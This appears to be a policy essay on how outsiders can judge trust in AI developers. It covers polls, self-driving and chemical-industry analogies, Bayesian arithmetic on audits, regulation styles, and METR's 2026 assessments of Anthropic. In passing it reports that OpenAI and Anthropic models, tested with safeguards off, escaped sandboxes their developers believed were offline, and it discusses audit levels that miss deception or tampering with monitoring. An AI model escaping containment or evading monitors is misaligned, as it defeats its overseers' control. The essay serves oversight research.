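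Pew asked more than 1,000 AI experts the same question, and 55 percent had little or no confidence in the companies, nearly the same share as among the public. But 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Fear of AI or ignorance about it therefore does not fully explain distrust of the companies.

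In the same Pew survey, 62 percent of adults also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Distrust of self-regulation by the industry's leaders was higher. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, 82 percent of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. That figure probably overstates hostility to the executives in general, because the group has an interest in such a result and the question asked about executives as regulators, a role for which they were the least popular choice.

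### Before and after an incident

None of these surveys can show how the incidents of 2026 affected trust. That would require asking comparable samples the same question shortly before and shortly after an incident. Even with a weekly poll, it would have been hard to isolate the effect of one incident, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published at least eight accounts of incidents between 21 July and 23 October, several only days apart. Other news overlapped with these accounts. In September the heads of leading companies called for AI development to slow down, which may have alarmed people more than any single incident. On the day Anthropic published its report on unintended actions, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers.

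Self-driving cars again offer better data. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and a few days later a Tesla driver died while using the car's driver-assistance system. The share of drivers who were afraid rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, and was still 71 percent early the next year. The share did not rise after the Cruise crash. It was 68 percent in January 2023 and 66 percent in January 2024, three months after California suspended Cruise's permits.

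Some of the 2018 rise, which looks like a clear reaction to two deaths, may have been the figure returning to its usual level. The same series had fallen by 15 points during 2017, from 78 to 63 percent, with no event to explain it. The flat result after Cruise also has more than one possible explanation. The pedestrian survived, fewer people may have heard about the case, and with two-thirds already afraid, many of those who would react badly had already done so. People also feared riding in the car, and few feared that the company would hide a video.

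If public opinion of AI companies follows this pattern, an incident without visible victims may not change national polls. The Hugging Face intrusion alarmed people in the field, but it injured nobody and took some technical knowledge to understand. A false tip about a murder did less damage but was easier to understand.

### When one company's failure affects the others

AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so the 2018 increase would have counted against every company, not just Uber. Regulators distinguished between companies. California let Waymo expand its paid service to Los Angeles a little over four months after suspending Cruise. Regulators could compare each company's permits and crash reports, whereas most of the public had only the news.

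Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one American chemical company lowered the share prices of others, with larger drops at more similar companies. Share prices reflect what investors expect to lose through regulation and lawsuits, so they are only indirect evidence of public trust.

An incident at one developer can reasonably lower trust in others. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested models with safeguards off, in environments that they wrongly believed had no internet access, and neither noticed straight away when the models got out. Someone who learned of OpenAI's incident on 21 July had good reason to suspect that other developers had the same weakness, and nine days later Anthropic confirmed that it did. An incident caused by something specific to one company, such as Cruise's dealings with its regulators, is much weaker evidence about its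 rivals.

The chemical industry responded to its bad reputation with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, and Barnett and King found that the contagion shrank afterwards. But King and Lenox (2000) had found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no real penalties for members that did nothing.

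## Using procedures and records together

King and Lenox could tell that Responsible Care was disappointing only because American law makes chemical plants report their toxic emissions, which gave them a record to compare with the programme's promises. Regulators could test Cruise's account of its crash because they had a procedure for demanding the video. The choice between process and track record is therefore partly false, since we can use each to test the other. Procedures can give evidence about harms that have not happened yet, and a record deserves trust only if someone independent keeps it. But a bad procedure gives almost no evidence, and a short calculation shows how much its quality matters.

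### What a clean audit is worth

In a third-party audit, outsiders who can see non-public information examine a developer's safety claims. Suppose again that a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that an audit finds serious faults in 80 percent of careless developers and 10 percent of careful ones. A careless developer then has a 20 percent chance of a clean result, and a careful one has a 90 percent chance. After one clean audit, the probability that the developer is careless falls from 50 percent to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.90), or about 18 percent. If the audit finds serious faults in only 15 percent of careless developers, the probability falls only to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.90), or about 49 percent.

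| What the outsider learns | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Probability of "careless" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result from the strong audit | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Clean result from the weak audit | 90% | 85% | 49% |
| Faults found by the strong audit | 10% | 80% | 89% |
| Faults found by the weak audit | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| At least one clean result from three strong audits, with the others kept secret | 99.9% | 49% | 33% |

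These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones for catastrophes, where five clean years lowered the same probability only from 50 to 48 percent. Under those earlier assumptions, a clean result from the strong audit provides about as much evidence as 78 years without a catastrophe, and one from the weak audit about as much as three years.

The last row assumes that a company hires three auditors, whose errors are independent, and publishes only a favourable report. This removes much of the strong audit's value, so outsiders need to know about every audit that a company commissions. A second clean audit that the company has not selected would lower the probability of "careless" from 18 to about 5 percent, but only if the second team's errors are independent of the first team's.

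Nobody knows at the outset whether an audit catches 80 percent of careless developers or 15 percent. Someone who thinks these two rates equally likely should put the probability that a developer is careless at about 37 percent after a clean result. For a better estimate, they need a track record for the auditor. A second team could repeat an audit with the same access and compare findings, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. A regulator could also plant known faults and count how many the auditors find. Either method would produce results within months, because it measures how often auditors miss faults without waiting for the faults to cause harm.

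### Judging people by method or by results

In a 1979 paper on employment contracts, the economist Bengt Holmström gave a general reason to use both kinds of evidence. An employer sees an employee's results but not the employee's effort, and the results depend partly on luck. He showed that the best contract uses any measure that adds information about effort beyond what the results provide. For example, average sales across an industry help an employer tell a lazy salesperson from one who worked hard in a recession.

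The principle is about pay, but the reasoning applies to trust, since ignoring informative evidence makes a judgement worse. In the example above, this means counting both the clean audit and the five clean years, which together put the probability of "careless" at about 17 percent. The record changes that figure by only one percentage point. An audit that only checked the company's own list of incidents would add nothing to an accurate list, however expensive it was.

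Evidence also changes when people know they will be judged by it. Holmström and Paul Milgrom later showed that when an employer can measure only some of an employee's duties, strong rewards for those duties draw effort away from the rest. Judging developers by their incident counts could likewise discourage them from looking for incidents.

In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to justify decisions improves thinking only under certain conditions. It helps most when people know beforehand that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who answer only for results tend to become defensive and may persist with a failing plan to justify having chosen it. This is a reason to let auditors of AI developers choose their own tests and keep them private, so that staff cannot prepare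 the answers the auditors want.

A later experiment found more benefit in holding people accountable for results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to be accountable for their method, their accuracy, both or neither. Every accountable group forecast better than the group that was not. People accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for method, and the gap grew over time, but those accountable for method shared more useful knowledge with others. People accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for method alone, and better at sharing knowledge than those accountable for accuracy alone.

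The forecasters learned within months whether they had been right, and they had many chances to improve. Developers get similar feedback about common faults but not about catastrophes. The experiment therefore supports judging a company by its results where results arrive often, but it gives no reason to think that a company would learn anything from a few years without a disaster.

### Results-based and management-based regulation

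Regulators have long faced the same choice. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules specify the equipment or methods a firm must use. Performance-based rules set a target, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the firm decide how to meet it. Management-based rules require the firm to analyse its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow it.

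Performance-based rules work when a regulator can measure the result, or a close proxy for it, at a reasonable cost. Technology-based rules work when firms resemble one another and their methods change slowly, so one prescription suits them all. If neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules, because firms know far more than the regulator about their own hazards.

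American meat inspection is one example of using procedures and records together. For most of the twentieth century, inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals harmful microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor them, and correct the cause of any breach. Plants do not need advance approval for their plans to do this. Inspectors can read the plans and records and also take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated food breaks the rules even if its paperwork is perfect.

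After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators took a similar approach to dangerous chemicals. Firms must analyse what could go wrong in each process, write procedures and audit their own compliance every three years. Environmental inspectors can arrive unannounced and check whether a firm has followed its plan. Massachusetts was more lenient when it tried to reduce the use of toxic chemicals. It required firms to write plans but not to carry them out, and kept the plans secret.

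Frontier AI developers fit the conditions for management-based rules because nobody can measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and the developers' methods change within months. California's law is management-based, since it requires large developers to write a framework and lets the state penalise them for ignoring it. The law is stricter than the Massachusetts rule, but it is weaker than meat inspection because no state inspector routinely takes samples.

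Coglianese and Lazer also give the main reason to be cautious, which is that a company's private interest and the public interest overlap only partly. Unless the regulator can make sure companies take public goals seriously when they plan, companies will probably not carry out costly plans. The vague promises in many companies' frameworks make this failure more likely, because an inspector cannot enforce a plan that commits the company to nothing.

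### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of audits for AI developers. Auditors would check whether a developer's safety claims are true and judge its practices against outside standards. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

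The audit would cover the whole company, because a finding about one product can be misleading. A public chatbot may be well protected while a more capable internal model has few safeguards. Even if a product is secure, thieves may be able to copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded data centre. Changes to a model's instructions or tools can also make a careful report out of date within days, so under the proposal, certificates would lapse when the conditions behind them change.

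Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They give the costs as loose estimates:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they would probably miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; use of the model and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; part of the model's workings, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Sophisticated fraud and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
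| 3, high | Years; the model's weights, training data and any internal process | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

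Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. This matters because the public punishes dishonesty more than incompetence, and the levels available now are poor at detecting dishonesty. They concede that financial audits also have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. They would let auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

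To keep auditors independent, the proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, make all auditors disclose conflicts of interest, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. An oversight body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The proposal models this body on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company.

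The hardest question is who should pay the auditors. If the developer chooses and pays an auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient to get more work. The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use the models, or a levy on the industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, though some have started to exclude AI harms from their policies. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options, because there is little evidence about which works best.

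Brundage now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several others who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that already evaluate models, so the people arguing for audits have some stake in their adoption.

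### Capture, cost and a shortage of auditors

A regulator or auditor is captured when it serves the organisations it is supposed to check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, for three reasons. First, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to decline the work. Second, METR has too few people for the job. Third, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

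Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Some people could therefore see an evaluator as too close to the companies while others see it as too hostile to them. Disclosing ties, as METR did, helps readers allow for them but does not remove them. Gyges's strongest point is about access, because it would hold even if every evaluator were fair.

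Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. Even a $5 million audit would cost Anthropic less than an hour's revenue. The same expense could stop a small company from releasing a model, which is a reason to require less of companies whose models are less capable.

Audits are limited more by a shortage of people than by a shortage of money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If a law suddenly required every developer to have a thorough audit, auditors might do the work quickly and badly, and the public would get the 15 percent audit while believing it had the 80 percent one.

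More staff would not help much if they lacked good methods. Cotra considers talk of auditing premature partly because the methods are not settled. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This objection is serious when the question is whether a model would secretly resist human control, but less so for simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, followed its own release rules, and published the unfavourable results.

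### What auditors had done by December 2026

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. Later in the year, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting much more access, similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six-person team used company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require some redactions.

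METR published its first results on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but it left out how close the company was to doubling its research speed. A safety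 record could not have revealed this, because nothing had gone wrong.

The same work also showed the arrangement's limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know the evidence exists and what METR concluded from it, but have to trust METR's judgement.

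On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that the pilot fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare them, but a blind spot at METR could affect the public's view of both. Two favourable reports from METR are therefore weaker evidence than two from teams that work differently.

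On 3 December the White House published dates for a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. All six agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The published dates don't include a deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, so the accord gives outsiders little evidence about safety until they can read the auditors' findings.

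### Which foundation suits which risk

The balance between procedures and records depends on how often a harm occurs and how easily people notice it.

| Kind of risk | Example | What deserves more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible harm | Faulty code, bad medical advice | Track record, if someone independent counts |
| Rare catastrophe | Help with a biological weapon | Procedures, including strong audits |
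| Slow, hidden harm | Emotional dependence, lost skills | Procedures that go looking for it |
| Decisions about values | How much risk is acceptable | Legitimate process |

When harms are frequent and visible, a company's results soon show whether it is good or bad, and a company with many injured customers deserves no credit for excellent procedures. Independent counts of the harms still matter, as the insurance claims against Waymo showed.

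Audits are better evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes than years without one. Smaller errors are too, if they share causes with the catastrophes. But a track record can become informative as evidence accumulates. Waymo's injury record did once its cars had driven enough miles, and a developer's record on cyberattacks could too, though the attacks that provided the evidence would harm people.

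A clean record on slow harms may mean only that nobody has looked. If students who rely on a chatbot gradually write less well, no single student will report an incident. Outsiders would need to follow users for years and compare them with people who use the product less, which requires data that developers hold. The right procedures for these risks mostly do not exist yet. California's and New York's rules for frontier developers do not cover harms from people's relationships with AI, and Brundage and colleagues leave the gradual loss of skills across society outside their proposal.

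Results cannot prove a decision about values right. A developer may have to decide how a model discusses abortion, or how much risk to the public is acceptable to release a useful medicine earlier. According to the moral argument for legitimacy, a good track record does not entitle the developer to settle such questions alone. Evidence still matters, because people cannot sensibly accept a risk without knowing roughly how large it is.

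### Developers A and B again

Developer A, which has no known incidents and answers to nobody, looks best on frequent and visible harms. Its customers would have noticed many of these and complained, so the absence of complaints is real evidence. Its clean years are almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe, and it could learn and prove more about that risk by admitting a good auditor than by waiting decades.

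A's spotless record may even be a reason for suspicion. The careful developer in the earlier example had one lesser incident a month on average, so it would have only about a 5 percent chance of going three months without one, and almost no chance of going three years. If A has reported none in three years, it probably either didn't look for incidents or didn't disclose the ones it found.

How much Developer B's one disclosed incident counts against it depends on what happened. If it was a lesser incident and the only one in a month, the same rates favour "careful" by about 11 to 1, provided the independent body has checked the count. A catastrophe would raise the probability that B is careless to about 95 percent, and a later clean result from the strong audit would lower it only to about 82 percent. After a catastrophe, the public should also ask why the independent body allowed the release.

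B has a clear advantage on slow harms and on values, but only if its overseers use their powers. They could order the long studies that A has no reason to pay for, and people who objected to a decision would have somewhere to take their objections. But if the oversight body caught only 15 percent of careless developers, its approval would be about as strong evidence of care as three more years without a catastrophe, which A could achieve without doing anything more.
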